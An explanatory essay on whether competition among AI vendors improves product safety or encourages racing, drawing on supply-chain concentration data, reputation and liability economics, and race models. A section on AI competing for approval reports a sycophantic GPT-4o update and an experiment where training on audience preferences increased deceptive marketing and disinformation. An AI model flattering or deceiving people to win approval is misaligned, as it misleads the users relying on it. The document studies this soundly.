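# Does competition between vendors make deployed AI safer, or faster and riskier?

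## What do vendor competition and safety mean for deployed AI?

An AI vendor is a company that sells access to an AI model or to a product built on one. Its customers include deployers, which are organisations, such as banks and hospitals, that use the AI in their work. Vendors compete for these customers on price, quality and how soon they can offer something new. People who think about AI policy disagree about whether this competition makes AI safer. Some think that having many suppliers makes a society more resilient, because customers can switch and no single failure stops everything. Others think that vendors skimp on safety work to release products sooner. Both could be right, because "competition" and "safety" can each mean more than one thing.

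### From chips to hospitals

A hospital that buys a tool for writing up patient notes depends on many companies besides the one it signs a contract with. The company that sells the tool, called an application vendor, may never have trained a model and instead pays a model developer for access to one. Developers that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are called frontier developers. They train and run their models in large data centres, which they own or rent from cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services. Those data centres use chips designed by companies such as Nvidia and made by chip manufacturers.

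In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) extracted a network of about 9,700 organisations from more than 13,000 public documents. They prefer "network" to "chain" because a firm can appear in several places at once. OpenAI, for example, does research, sells models and runs a chatbot. A cloud provider may train its own models, which makes it both a supplier to other developers and their rival. The map has gaps because private deals leave no public trace. It also doesn't measure substitutability, which is how quickly and cheaply a deployer can replace one supplier with another.

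Competition can be strong at one layer of this network and weak at the next. A hospital might have forty companies competing on price to sell it note-taking tools, all using models from the same two developers, which both use chips from one designer. A fault at one developer could still disable half the tools, and a hospital that switched in a hurry might choose another tool that had failed for the same reason.

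### Number, concentration and competition

Concentration is the degree to which a few suppliers account for a market's sales. Economists usually measure it with the Herfindahl index, which is calculated by squaring each supplier's percentage market share and adding up the squares.

Four vendors with 25 per cent of the market each give an index of 4 × 625, or 2,500. Four vendors with 70, 10, 10 and 10 per cent give 4,900 + 100 + 100 + 100, or 5,200. The index more than doubles because squaring the shares gives the largest supplier most of the weight. A monopoly scores 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which is four for the even market and a little under two for the lopsided one. Buyers in the lopsided market can choose among four vendors, but it is about as concentrated as a duopoly. Both examples are above 1,800,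 the level at which US competition agencies call a market highly concentrated.

Competition, as distinct from concentration, is how much business a supplier loses to rivals when its offer is worse. Ten equal vendors whose customers cannot leave hardly compete, yet they score 1,000 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman concentration index, while two equal vendors with interchangeable products score 5,000 and may compete hard for every contract. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, acknowledges that competition economists have warned for years against inferring market power directly from the index. A high score may simply mean that an efficient firm won its customers fairly.

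With that caution, the index does allow a comparison across layers. Akimitsu compiled the following figures, which stood as of July 2026.

| Layer | Leading share | Herfindahl index |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models (usage on one platform) | 19% (top firm) | about 1,150 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (top three) | 1,410 |
| Chip design software | 74% (top three) | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside an AI chip | about 57% (top firm) | 4,174 |
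| AI accelerators, the chips that train and run models | 86% (one firm) | not reported |
| Advanced packaging, which joins memory and logic | 90% (one firm) | 8,100 |
| Machines that print the finest circuits | 100% (one firm) | 10,000 |

Market concentration rises steeply from finished models back to hardware. The table has no full index for accelerators, but the 86% share alone would contribute 7,396 points (86 squared). The figure for models is the least reliable in the table, and other data on that layer suggest the opposite.

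Akimitsu makes a calculation that matters more for safety than for prices. If an input makes up 1 per cent of a product's cost, a 10 per cent rise in the input's price raises that cost by about 0.1 per cent, too little for anyone downstream to notice. But if the input disappears, production stops, however little it used to cost. Akimitsu's example is gallium, a metal that makes up a negligible share of a chip's cost and comes almost entirely from China. Similarly, a hospital with a small AI bill has much more to fear from losing its model overnight than from a price increase.

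### Two senses of safety

Product safety is how rarely one vendor's system causes harm in use. Resilience is how well deployers as a group keep working when a supplier fails. Competition can improve one while harming the other.

Competition between vendors can make AI products less safe while making the hospitals that use them more resilient to outages. Suppose 100 hospitals all use one vendor's diagnostic assistant. The vendor tests at length and harmful errors are rare, but when its servers fail, all 100 hospitals lose the assistant. Then three rivals enter, the four vendors split the hospitals evenly, and each shortens its testing to keep up with the rest. Patients suffer more harmful errors, but an outage at one vendor now affects only 25 hospitals, and some of those may be able to borrow a rival's system for the day.

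If each of the four vendors breaks down as often as the old monopolist did, and no hospital can switch, there are four times as many outages, each a quarter of the size. The average loss stays the same, but the worst outage is smaller. That matters a lot to a health system that can cope with 25 hospitals in trouble but not with 100. Even this benefit depends on the vendors failing at different times. A common-cause failure, one fault that disables several suppliers at once, can cause an outage as large as the monopolist's.

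Competition can also make AI products safer while increasing the damage a single outage can do. Suppose hospitals can see which assistant makes the fewest errors, and buy that one. Vendors then compete on safety and errors fall, but the winner ends up serving 90 hospitals out of 100, and an outage at that vendor leaves all 90 without their assistant at once.

Open-weight models are good for resilience but do worse on product safety. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone can download and run a copy. A deployer with its own copy keeps it even if the developer goes bankrupt or withdraws the service. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* claims that these models trail the frontier only on safety, although measurements of capability still put them some months behind.

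### The resilience argument and the race argument

The resilience argument for competition is that any supplier will eventually fail, whether through a technical fault, a bankruptcy, a court order or a dispute with a government. If every deployer depends on that supplier, they all stop at once and have no alternative. With several suppliers, most deployers can carry on and the rest can switch. Being able to switch also helps before any failure, because a vendor whose customers can easily leave has a reason to keep its service reliable and cannot dictate terms.

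Evidence from other industries supports part of this. Akimitsu cites Barrot and Sauvagnat (2016), who found that natural disasters that struck suppliers also imposed large losses on their customers, with the damage concentrated where the input was specific and hard to substitute. The argument therefore depends on whether customers can switch vendors at the layer where the failure happens, not just on how many vendors there are. Cen and colleagues make the related point that bottlenecks can turn a local shock into a system-wide one.

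The race argument is that vendors cut safety work to save time when they are in a race, meaning competition in which arriving first brings a large extra reward. Safety work takes months, and buyers cannot see most of it. Part of the harm from skipping it is an externality, which means it falls on people who had no part in the decision, such as a patient who never chose the hospital's software. If two equally skilled developers each plan six months of testing and one cuts its testing to three, that developer reaches the market first and takes most of it, so the other cuts too. They still arrive at the same time, but with products tested for half as long. Neither can return to six months alone without losing most of the market. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party gains by changing only its own choice, and the two developers can be stuck in it even though both would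 prefer that they each test for six months.

The argument that racing makes AI riskier is strong because it does not require any developer to be reckless. A developer that cares a great deal about safety may still reason that, if it holds back, a less careful rival will lead. For the gravest harms, the argument also uses the hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet. A hazard rate of 1 per cent a month adds up to a chance of about 11 per cent over a year. If racing raises that rate and the disaster is irreversible, switching vendors afterwards cannot undo the harm. Extra developers do not obviously make a race worse, and theorists have built formal models to work out whether they do.

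The resilience and race arguments both depend on customers being able to leave a vendor. This lets customers escape a vendor that fails, but it also puts vendors under pressure to compete. That pressure favours safety if customers abandon vendors whose products cause harm, and speed if they go to whoever ships first. The arguments also apply to somewhat different layers of the supply chain. The race is mainly among frontier developers, while a failure that halts deployers can start anywhere from the chip factory to the application. A person could therefore consistently want many cloud and application vendors and still worry about each new entrant at the frontier.

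### The market in late 2026

Several companies sell models of nearly equal strength. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of its yearly AI survey, gives ratings from the Arena leaderboard, where people vote on models' answers. In March 2026 Anthropic stood at 1,503, xAI at 1,495, Google at 1,494 and OpenAI at 1,481, with the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek at 1,449 and 1,424. The ratings work like chess ratings, so by the standard formula the 22-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI means that voters would prefer Anthropic's answer about 53% of the time. Stanford HAI warns that the ratings may partly reflect adaptation to the platform.

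Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into a single capabilities index and finds that the leading models are similarly close. In Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a two-point lead amounts to less than two months of progress. Hong (2026) notes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that by November, newer models from the same two companies, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, topped the index.

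Close overall scores can hide differences that matter to a deployer. On software engineering alone, Lee puts Fable 5.1 ahead, 167 to 164. In late November, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark covering eleven fields, from chip design to law, but called it bad at software engineering. A company that writes code with one vendor's model and has to switch may get a replacement that is equally capable overall but worse at coding.

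The best open-weight models trailed the closed frontier by four months on average in the first part of 2026, according to Epoch AI. Its October 2025 estimate was about three months, so the gap had not been closing. The gap is wider in cyber capabilities, where Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at 6 to 7 months as of October 2026. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute found a cyber lag of 4 to 7 months for GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June, compared with 6 to 10 months in the institute's earlier internal evaluations. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged the same model significantly less capable in this area than the strongest closed American models. A deployer that fell back on an open-weight model would, for most purposes, be using a model less than a year behind the frontier.

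Prices for a given level of performance have dropped very fast. An earlier Epoch AI study found that the price of matching GPT-4 on a set of doctoral-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 a year. Across all the milestones it examined, the factor ranged from 9 to 900. Estimates vary a lot with the method. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites another analysis in which prices fell by a factor of 24.5 a year on one mathematics test and only 3.23 on another. The newest models are getting cheaper as well. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens (the word fragments that models process) and $40 per million output tokens. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that this is considerably less than its predecessor cost. Falling prices are only weak evidence of competition. Vendors that fear losing customers would probably cut prices, but better chips and algorithms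 would lower costs even in a market with little competition.

How concentrated the model layer is depends on whose usage one counts. Akimitsu's low figure comes from OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many companies' models, where a dozen suppliers share the traffic. People who sign up for such a service are presumably the ones most willing to switch. But when the investment firm a16z surveyed technology chiefs at large companies, it found that OpenAI took about 56 per cent of their spending on models. That share alone contributes 3,136 points to a Herfindahl index, well past the American threshold. The survey covered only 100 executives, and a16z is an investor in OpenAI, as The Decoder notes. It is probably still a better guide to banks and hospitals than the OpenRouter data.

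Most large deployers nonetheless buy from more than one vendor. In the same survey, 81 per cent used three or more model families in testing or production, up from 68 per cent a year earlier, according to eMarketer's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality*. Usage records from Okta, which sells login software, show that a majority of its enterprise customers used several AI platforms in June 2026. Data from the monitoring company Datadog show that 69 per cent of companies run three or more models, though these can all come from one vendor, according to IT Brief Australia's *Companies spread AI across multiple models amid failures* (2026). None of these figures measures how many companies have a backup vendor. A bank that uses one vendor's model for customer service and another's for writing code has no backup for either unless it has prepared a switch.

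The cloud layer beneath AI models has three large firms and a growing number of smaller ones. In the third quarter of 2026 Amazon held 26 per cent of the market, Microsoft 19 and Google 16, according to Synergy Research Group data reported in Haranas's *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026). Their combined share was 61 per cent, slightly below the 63 per cent reported a year before in Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). The sum of their squared shares, a rough measure of concentration, fell from 1,410 to 1,293. The market grew by 55 per cent in a year, to $168 billion a quarter, and two frontier developers entered the top ten cloud providers, SpaceX (which bought xAI earlier in the year) with 3 per cent and Anthropic with 2. Many deployers reach their models through one of the big clouds, so two model contracts can depend on a single cloud provider. Financial regulators have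 tried to measure this kind of reliance among banks.

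## When do customers reward a vendor for a safer product?

Economists treat a vendor's incentive to make its product safe mainly as a problem of reputation. A vendor that skips safety tests saves money now but risks losing later sales, so its choice depends on how the saving compares with the expected loss.

### What a vendor has to lose

Suppose a vendor earns a steady profit of $10 million a year and could save $15 million by skipping the tests on its next product. If it discounts future money at 10 per cent a year, its future profits are worth $10 million / 0.10 = $100 million today. If it skips the tests, there is a 20 per cent chance that customers find out and leave for good. The expected loss is 20 per cent of $100 million, or $20 million, which is more than the $15 million saved, so the vendor runs the tests.

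Written out, the vendor keeps testing as long as

saving < (chance of discovery and lost custom) × (yearly profit ÷ discount rate).

Suppose a rival arrives and competition halves the vendor's profit to 5 a year. Its future profit, which banking economists call franchise value, is now worth 50. The expected loss is only 10, so the vendor skips the tests. Its managers may care about safety as much as before, but they have less future profit to protect.

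But the rival also gives customers an alternative. Without one, a hospital may complain about a faulty tool but keep paying for it. If easier switching doubles the chance of losing the customers to 40 per cent, the expected loss returns to 20 (40 per cent of 50), and the vendor resumes testing. With profit at 5, the tests pay for themselves once that chance exceeds 30 per cent.

In theory, competition can either weaken or strengthen a firm's incentive to maintain quality. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) reviews standard theories in which firms keep quality up to protect future profit, so competition that reduces this profit weakens the incentive. It also cites a model by Hörner (2002) in which losing a reputation becomes a real threat only when customers can switch to a rival.

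*The effect of competition intensity on software security* (Jo, 2017) models both effects in the market for web browsers. Browsers are free, and each vendor earns a fixed sum per user from advertising. Loyal users never switch, and the rest divide among the vendors in proportion to how secure each browser is. Each vendor then chooses a level of security proportional to the square root of (1 − B)(n − 1)/n², where n is the number of vendors and B is the share of users who are loyal.

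In this model, a monopolist with no loyal users chooses a security level of zero because its users have nowhere else to go. Two vendors choose 0.50 each, three choose 0.47, four choose 0.43 and ten choose 0.30. Security falls as more vendors join because each wins fewer users by improving. It also falls when users are loyal: if half of them refuse to switch, two vendors choose 0.35 each instead of 0.50. If the model is right, a regulator would improve security more by making it easier to leave a vendor than by attracting a fifth or sixth one.

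### What buyers can see

Buyers notice price and speed at once and outages within days, but rare errors are much harder to see. Suppose one diagnostic assistant makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 cases and a rival's makes one twice as often. A hospital that runs 1,000 cases has a 90 per cent chance of seeing no such error with the safer product and an 82 per cent chance with the other, so it learns almost nothing from its own experience about which to buy. If a hundred such hospitals for each product pooled their records, they would see about 10 errors from the safer one and 20 from the other, enough of a difference to guide their choice.

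This assumes that the hospital recognises an error when one happens. A missed tumour may be discovered two years later, after the vendor has replaced the model several times, and perhaps nobody will connect the error to the software.

Some evidence from ordinary software suggests that vendors fix security flaws faster once the flaws are public. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* uses records from CERT, a centre that coordinates responses to such flaws. After a flaw became public, the chance that the vendor would release a fix at any given moment rose nearly two and a half times. Vendors were faster to fix severe flaws and slower to fix flaws that CERT had not disclosed. Some of the pressure presumably came from attackers, who can also read disclosures, rather than from customers.

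### Harm to outsiders, and liability

A vendor deciding how safe to make its product does not count externalities, such as harm to a hospital's patients, unless customers leave because of them. Product liability law, which makes sellers pay for harm their products cause, can make the vendor count the patients' losses.

The vendor in the earlier example saves 15 by skipping its tests and expects to lose 10 in business, for a profit of 5. If the tests would prevent an expected 30 of harm to patients, they would be worth the 15, but the vendor skips them because patients bear the harm. If courts make it pay for a quarter of that harm, its expected loss rises to 10 + 7.5 = 17.5, which is more than it saves, so it tests. This works only if the vendor can pay. A start-up with 2 in the bank couldn't pay a judgment for 7.5, so the threat of one would do little to deter it.

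*Market Structure, Liability, and Product Safety* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2016) surveys how economists have modelled liability in markets with few sellers. On the traditional view, the number of rivals does not affect safety. A vendor that pays for all the harm it causes keeps spending on safety until another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of harm, and in the simplest models a monopolist stops at the same level of safety as one vendor among ten.

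In later models, the answer depends on the market. Chen and Hua (2017), in *Competition, Product Safety, and Product Liability*, combine liability with reputation. In their model, each vendor's product suits some customers better than its rivals' products do. Full liability has a drawback, because customers who expect compensation may take less care. For example, a hospital might stop checking an AI assistant's notes. Chen and Hua find that partial liability, together with the fear of losing a reputation, can be enough to make vendors invest in safety.

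They also distinguish between two kinds of competition. When products become more alike, a vendor gains less from protecting its reputation, so liability has to provide more of the incentive for safety. When the number of vendors rises, each has a smaller reputation at stake but also saves less by cutting safety, because it sells less. As vendors enter, the best level of liability can therefore rise over one range and fall over another. The leading AI models are now close in overall ability, so the first result seems more relevant to them.

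Vendors can also try to escape liability by contract. *Product Safety, Contracts, and Liability* (Hua and Spier, 2019) considers customers who differ in how often they have accidents. If the accident-prone customers gain the least from the product, net of their accident losses, the vendor voluntarily accepts liability and invests the efficient amount in safety. If they gain the most, it disclaims liability and invests too little.

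The likely reason is that a vendor designs its offer around customers who are nearly indifferent about buying. When those customers rarely have accidents, they won't pay extra for safety. AI may often fit this case. A hospital that runs an assistant on every patient gets the most benefit and has the most accidents, while the customer who might not buy is the occasional user. Hua and Spier conclude that legal intervention, including limits on disclaimers, is necessary.

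### Newcomers under a looser standard

The public may hold famous vendors to a stricter standard than unknown ones, because the same fault is more likely to make headlines at a famous company. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) models how this affects market entry. Each company in the model trains on a mixture of data, some for performance and some for safety, and D measures how much the two goals conflict. If a company with unlimited data puts a weight α on performance, its performance loss is (1 − α)²D and its safety loss is α²D. The company has to keep its safety loss under a ceiling to avoid damage to its reputation.

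If D is 1 and the established company's ceiling is 0.25, the highest weight it can put on performance is 0.5, which leaves it with a performance loss of 0.25. A newcomer with a ceiling of 0.49 can raise the weight to 0.7, and with unlimited data its performance loss would be only 0.09. Its data is limited, so its loss will be higher, but it still matches the established company if that loss is no more than 0.25. It can therefore enter with far less data than its rival holds.

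On this account, safety demands that fall mainly on large vendors would make the market less concentrated by letting in vendors whose products are less safe. That is a problem for anyone who wants both many suppliers and careful ones. The effect depends on the public noticing less when a small vendor causes harm than when a large one does.

### When the buyer wants a safe product

A company that runs software with a security flaw may suffer the break-in itself, so it wants the vendor to fix the flaw quickly. The same flaw often appears in several vendors' products. Arora, Forman and colleagues (2005) used this overlap in *Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release* to compare how long vendors facing different degrees of competition took to release a patch, a small update that repairs a flaw. Patches came 52 days sooner on average where customers could compare a vendor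 with others that sold a similar product.

A second effect, which sped up patches by about 24 days, came from the risk that another vendor with the same flaw, whether or not it was a competitor, would patch first and reveal the flaw to attackers. Larger vendors also patched faster. A 10 per cent increase in a product's sales was associated with a patch about two and a half days earlier, as one would expect if vendors with more customers to lose take more care. The journal version, *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (2010), also supports both effects.

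Evidence on corporate misconduct in general also supports the reputation argument. *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (2023) reports that firms under competitive pressure tend to spend more on safety and have lower injury rates. Firms that misbehaved did worse in their markets afterward, but the effect was significant only where they faced competition. This fits the argument's assumption that customers need another vendor to switch to.

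Jo examined 586 browser flaws that vendors patched between 2007 and 2016. Unlike Arora and colleagues, Jo found that vendors responded faster when the market was more concentrated, although a very dominant vendor responded more slowly. The later journal version, *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security* (2024), covers 2009 to 2018 and shows the same pattern. Arora and colleagues studied many kinds of software between 2000 and 2003 and measured competition by the vendors that shared a flaw, while Jo studied one kind of free product and measured market concentration. Both results may be right for their own markets. A model that a bank buys under contract seems closer to the software in the earlier study, and a free chatbot seems closer to a browser.

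Quick repairs also provide only limited safety. *Sell First Fix Later* models a vendor that can repair every copy of its software for one fixed cost. Such a vendor has an incentive to release a buggier product early and fix it once the market has grown. A monopolist in this model releases its product later and with fewer bugs than would be best for society. AI vendors that run models on their own servers can likewise change them for every user at once, which makes early release more tempting. A later fix does little for a customer whom the first version harmed.

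### When the buyer wants a lenient answer

Some customers want the vendor to be less careful. Car owners want their cars to pass emissions tests, and the people who breathe the exhaust have no say in which garage does the test. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, examined 28 million tests at 11,423 stations in New York State between 2007 and 2010. The state fixed the price of a test, so stations could not undercut one another, but they could compete by passing more cars. Owners whose cars failed were 11 per cent less likely to come back the next year, and those who left also took their repair business elsewhere.

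Each additional rival within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks, raised the pass rate by roughly 0.07 percentage points. Since 93 per cent of cars already passed, about 7,000 in every 100,000 would fail. One more rival turned some 70 of those failures into passes, so one in every hundred cars that should have failed stayed on the road.

Cars in areas with many stations might be in better condition, so Bennett and colleagues looked for cases where competition should make no difference. Fleet stations test only their own organisation's vehicles and have no customers to lose, and their pass rates did not rise with the number of stations nearby. Rivals also had no clear effect on the results of luxury cars, whose owners seldom shop around. Because of a change in the rules, mechanics could more easily fake a pass for cars from before the 2001 model year by clearing their stored fault codes. An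 extra rival raised the pass rate of these older cars by about 0.25 points but hardly changed that of newer ones. These comparisons make a strong case that stations cheated to keep customers.

New stations responded about four times as strongly to rivals as established ones did. The reputation calculation helps to explain this, because 40 per cent of new stations stopped testing within a year. A firm that faces that risk every year and discounts at 10 per cent would value a profit of 10 a year at about 12, compared with 100 for a firm that expects to last. A 20 per cent chance of losing its customers then costs it only 2.4. An AI start-up that may run out of money within a year is in a similar position.

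Credit rating agencies have a similar conflict. Investors rely on their grades to judge how likely a bond's borrower is to repay, but the borrower pays for the grade and wants a high one. Moody's and Standard & Poor's long dominated the business. A third agency, Fitch, issued fewer than one in ten ratings in the typical industry in 1997 and about a third by 2007, and its share grew faster in some industries than in others. Becker and Milbourn used these differences to see how the older agencies reacted.

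Where Fitch gained market share, the established agencies' ratings rose, became less closely related to the interest rates that investors demanded, and predicted default less well. In one of the tests, firms that Standard & Poor's had graded as risky defaulted within three years 7.7 times as often as firms it had graded as safe when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as often when Fitch's share was high.

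Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, dispute part of this. Once they controlled for hidden differences between industries, they found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings. Becker and Milbourn had also tried to exclude such differences, partly by predicting Fitch's growth from its position in 1995, so the disagreement is about whether their methods succeeded. Results for government ratings are also mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* reports that the two older agencies gave higher ratings after Fitch gained share and lower ones after a smaller agency, DBRS, did. The emissions study is better evidence that competition can corrupt a test, because it includes stations that have neighbours but no customers to lose.

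Competition does not always make ratings worse. Becker and Milbourn point to research finding that it improves the work of stock analysts. Investors who use the analysts' advice pay for it indirectly, and short-term forecasts soon prove right or wrong, whereas a bond rating may take ten years to check. Becker and Milbourn also cite a study in which insurance ratings became more informative when a second agency challenged a monopolist. This fits Jo's model, in which the second vendor does the most good.

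### AI that competes for approval

Like the companies that wanted their software patched, many corporate buyers of AI are harmed themselves when the product fails. A bank bears the loss when its fraud detector misses a fraud, and a company suffers when its coding assistant leaks its source code. Such buyers employ specialists who can run trials and write security requirements into contracts. Vendors that want their business have good reason to compete on security and reliability, at least on the aspects that a trial can reveal.

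The same company may want leniency in another purchase. A retailer gains for a while from an AI sales assistant that exaggerates. A developer that hires an outside firm to audit its model may, like the bond issuer, prefer an auditor who is easy to please. Whether the buyer suffers when the product is wrong therefore matters more than whether the buyer is a company or a consumer.

Bad advice from a chatbot often harms the people who asked for it, but they may not realise this, and they can enjoy a flattering answer as they read it. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model praised poor ideas and encouraged people's anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

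In early May, OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that its changes had together weakened the signal that limited flattery. Before the release, some of its expert testers had felt that the model's manner was slightly off. But the standard tests looked good, users in a small trial liked the new version, and OpenAI released it.

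Users who rate answers can reward a model for agreeing with them, much as car owners reward a garage for passing their cars. Reputational pressure worked quickly in this case, but the flattery was so crude that people noticed it and shared examples. Milder flattery might have gone on pleasing them for months. The episode is weaker evidence about competition itself, because a monopolist that trained its model on users' approval could make the same mistake. It would have less reason to seek approval, though, if its users could not leave.

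El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when a developer trains a model to win over an audience. They used two small open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, on three tasks: selling products, campaigning for election candidates and writing social media posts about news. For each item, a model wrote two messages, and twenty simulated people with different personalities, all played by another AI model, chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning messages. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the audience's reasons. A separate model checked the messages for deception and other harm, and human reviewers checked the accuracy of those checks.

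The table gives results for the second version. "Extra wins" means how many percentage points a model's win rate is above 50 per cent, the rate it would score against an equal.

| Model and task | Extra wins over the untrained model | Type of falsehood | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 0.5 | misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Llama, sales | 5.9 | misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
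| Qwen, elections | 3.0 | disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama, elections | 4.9 | disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Qwen, social media | 7.5 | disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama, social media | 2.4 | disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou report that harmful behaviour increased in nine of ten cases, even though they had told the models to stay truthful. This behaviour included populist rhetoric and encouragement to do unsafe things. The exception was Llama on social media, which became more popular and more accurate.

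Their percentage increases can sound more alarming than the underlying rates. Llama's misrepresentation in sales rose by 14 per cent, or about one more misleading pitch in every 300. The abstract also pairs some gains with harms that seem to come from different training runs, such as Llama's extra votes with Qwen's extra disinformation. The clearest large harm was in Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation nearly tripled.

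Real people shared some of the simulated audience's preferences. When shown pairs of product descriptions written by Llama, they chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 per cent. El and Zou did not vary the number of competing vendors, so the experiment does not show whether four rivals would deceive more than two. It does suggest that a vendor can end up with a less honest model without anyone deciding to deceive, because the audience chooses which descriptions win.

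Some of these falsehoods would lose a seller customers later. In one example, the trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone, though the product description never mentioned silicone. If the claim is false, the buyer will find out when the parcel arrives and can shop elsewhere next time. But in another example, a post about a bombing put the death toll at 80 when the news article had reported at least 78. A reader who liked that post would probably never learn of the error, so would have no reason to stop reading.

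## Do more developers make a race more dangerous?

Fear of losing later sales restrains a vendor less in a race, where whoever arrives first may lead the market for years. Three simple models of competition to develop a dangerous technology give different results when more developers join. In one, an extra developer usually makes a disaster more likely, and in another it always does. In the third, most of the danger appears when a second developer joins the first, and further developers reduce it slightly. In all three, developers simultaneously choose how careful to be and cannot adjust later.

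### Skill and caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, that is equally likely to be any number from 0 to µ. It also chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Only the winner's precautions affect the outcome, because the other teams never finish.

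A larger µ makes skill matter more relative to caution. A team gains at most one point by dropping all its precautions. That point seldom changes the winner when capabilities range from 0 to 10, but when they range from 0 to 1, it can let a weak, reckless team beat a strong, careful one.

Unlike pure rivals, teams may also not mind losing very much. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

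Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI research was close to this situation, because people knew what resources they had but not what building AI would take. All n teams then choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, it gains and loses as follows:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. A win is worth s to the team and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), a difference of se, so the team gains ε × se/µ.
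- If it wins, its AI is more likely to cause a disaster by ε. It wins with probability 1/n, so it loses ε/n.

Teams keep cutting safety until the gain equals the loss, which happens when se/µ = 1/n. This gives

s = µ/(en), and a disaster probability of 1 − µ/(en).

If µ is at least as large as en, every team takes full precautions and the risk is zero.

When µ and e are both 1, the probability of disaster is 50 per cent with two teams and 80 per cent with five. Suppose every team starts at s = 0.5. A team that cuts its safety by 0.01 gains 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 from its better odds of winning. With one rival, it also loses 0.01 × 1/2 = 0.005, so it has no reason to cut further. With four rivals, the gain is the same but the loss is only 0.01 × 1/5 = 0.002, because each team is less likely to be the one whose carelessness matters. The teams therefore keep cutting until s is 0.2.

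### What the teams know

Now suppose each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. In equilibrium, a team with capability x chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), capped at 1, which is full safety. Weak teams skimp the most because they are unlikely to win and so unlikely to face the consequences. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some evidence that people behave similarly. Players in its two-person race tended to choose fast, unsafe development when they were behind.

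With private knowledge of this kind, adding teams can make the race safer. Write k for en − e + 1, the capability at which a team starts to take every precaution. Armstrong and colleagues calculate the probability of disaster as

1 − nµ/((n + 1)k) when µ is below k, and kⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) when it is not.

When e is 0.5, k is 1.5 for two teams and 3 for five. If µ is 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56 per cent to 72 per cent. If µ is 4, the same change slightly lowers the risk, from 1.5²/(3 × 4²), or 4.7 per cent, to 3⁵/(6 × 4⁵), or 4.0 per cent.

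When µ is 4, adding teams has two opposing effects. With five teams instead of two, a team needs a capability of 3 rather than 1.5 before it takes every precaution, so the chance that the winner has skimped on precautions rises from 14 to 24 per cent. But the best of five teams is usually stronger than the best of two, and a winner that has skimped has usually skimped less. Its average chance of causing a disaster is one in three with two teams and one in six with five. Multiplying these chances gives an overall risk of disaster of 4.7 per cent with two teams and 4.0 per cent with five.

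This reversal is a weak argument for having more developers, because extra teams help only where the race is already fairly safe. At this level of enmity, five teams are safer than two only once µ exceeds about 3.8, when the risk is already down to about 5 per cent.

If every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's safety level depends on its lead over the second team. When enmity is 1, the second team would rather drop all its precautions than lose, so the leader can stay ahead only if its safety level is no higher than its lead. When enmity is 0.5, the second team will go no lower than half the leader's safety level, because below that it would prefer the leader to win. The leader can then stay ahead with a safety level of up to twice its lead, so a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of 0.6, which leaves a 40 per cent chance of disaster. More teams usually means a smaller gap between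 the top two, so the risk always rises with the number of teams.

The formulas give these probabilities of disaster at e = 0.5:

| What each team knows | Two teams, µ = 1 | Five teams, µ = 1 | Two teams, µ = 4 | Five teams, µ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 12% | 27% |

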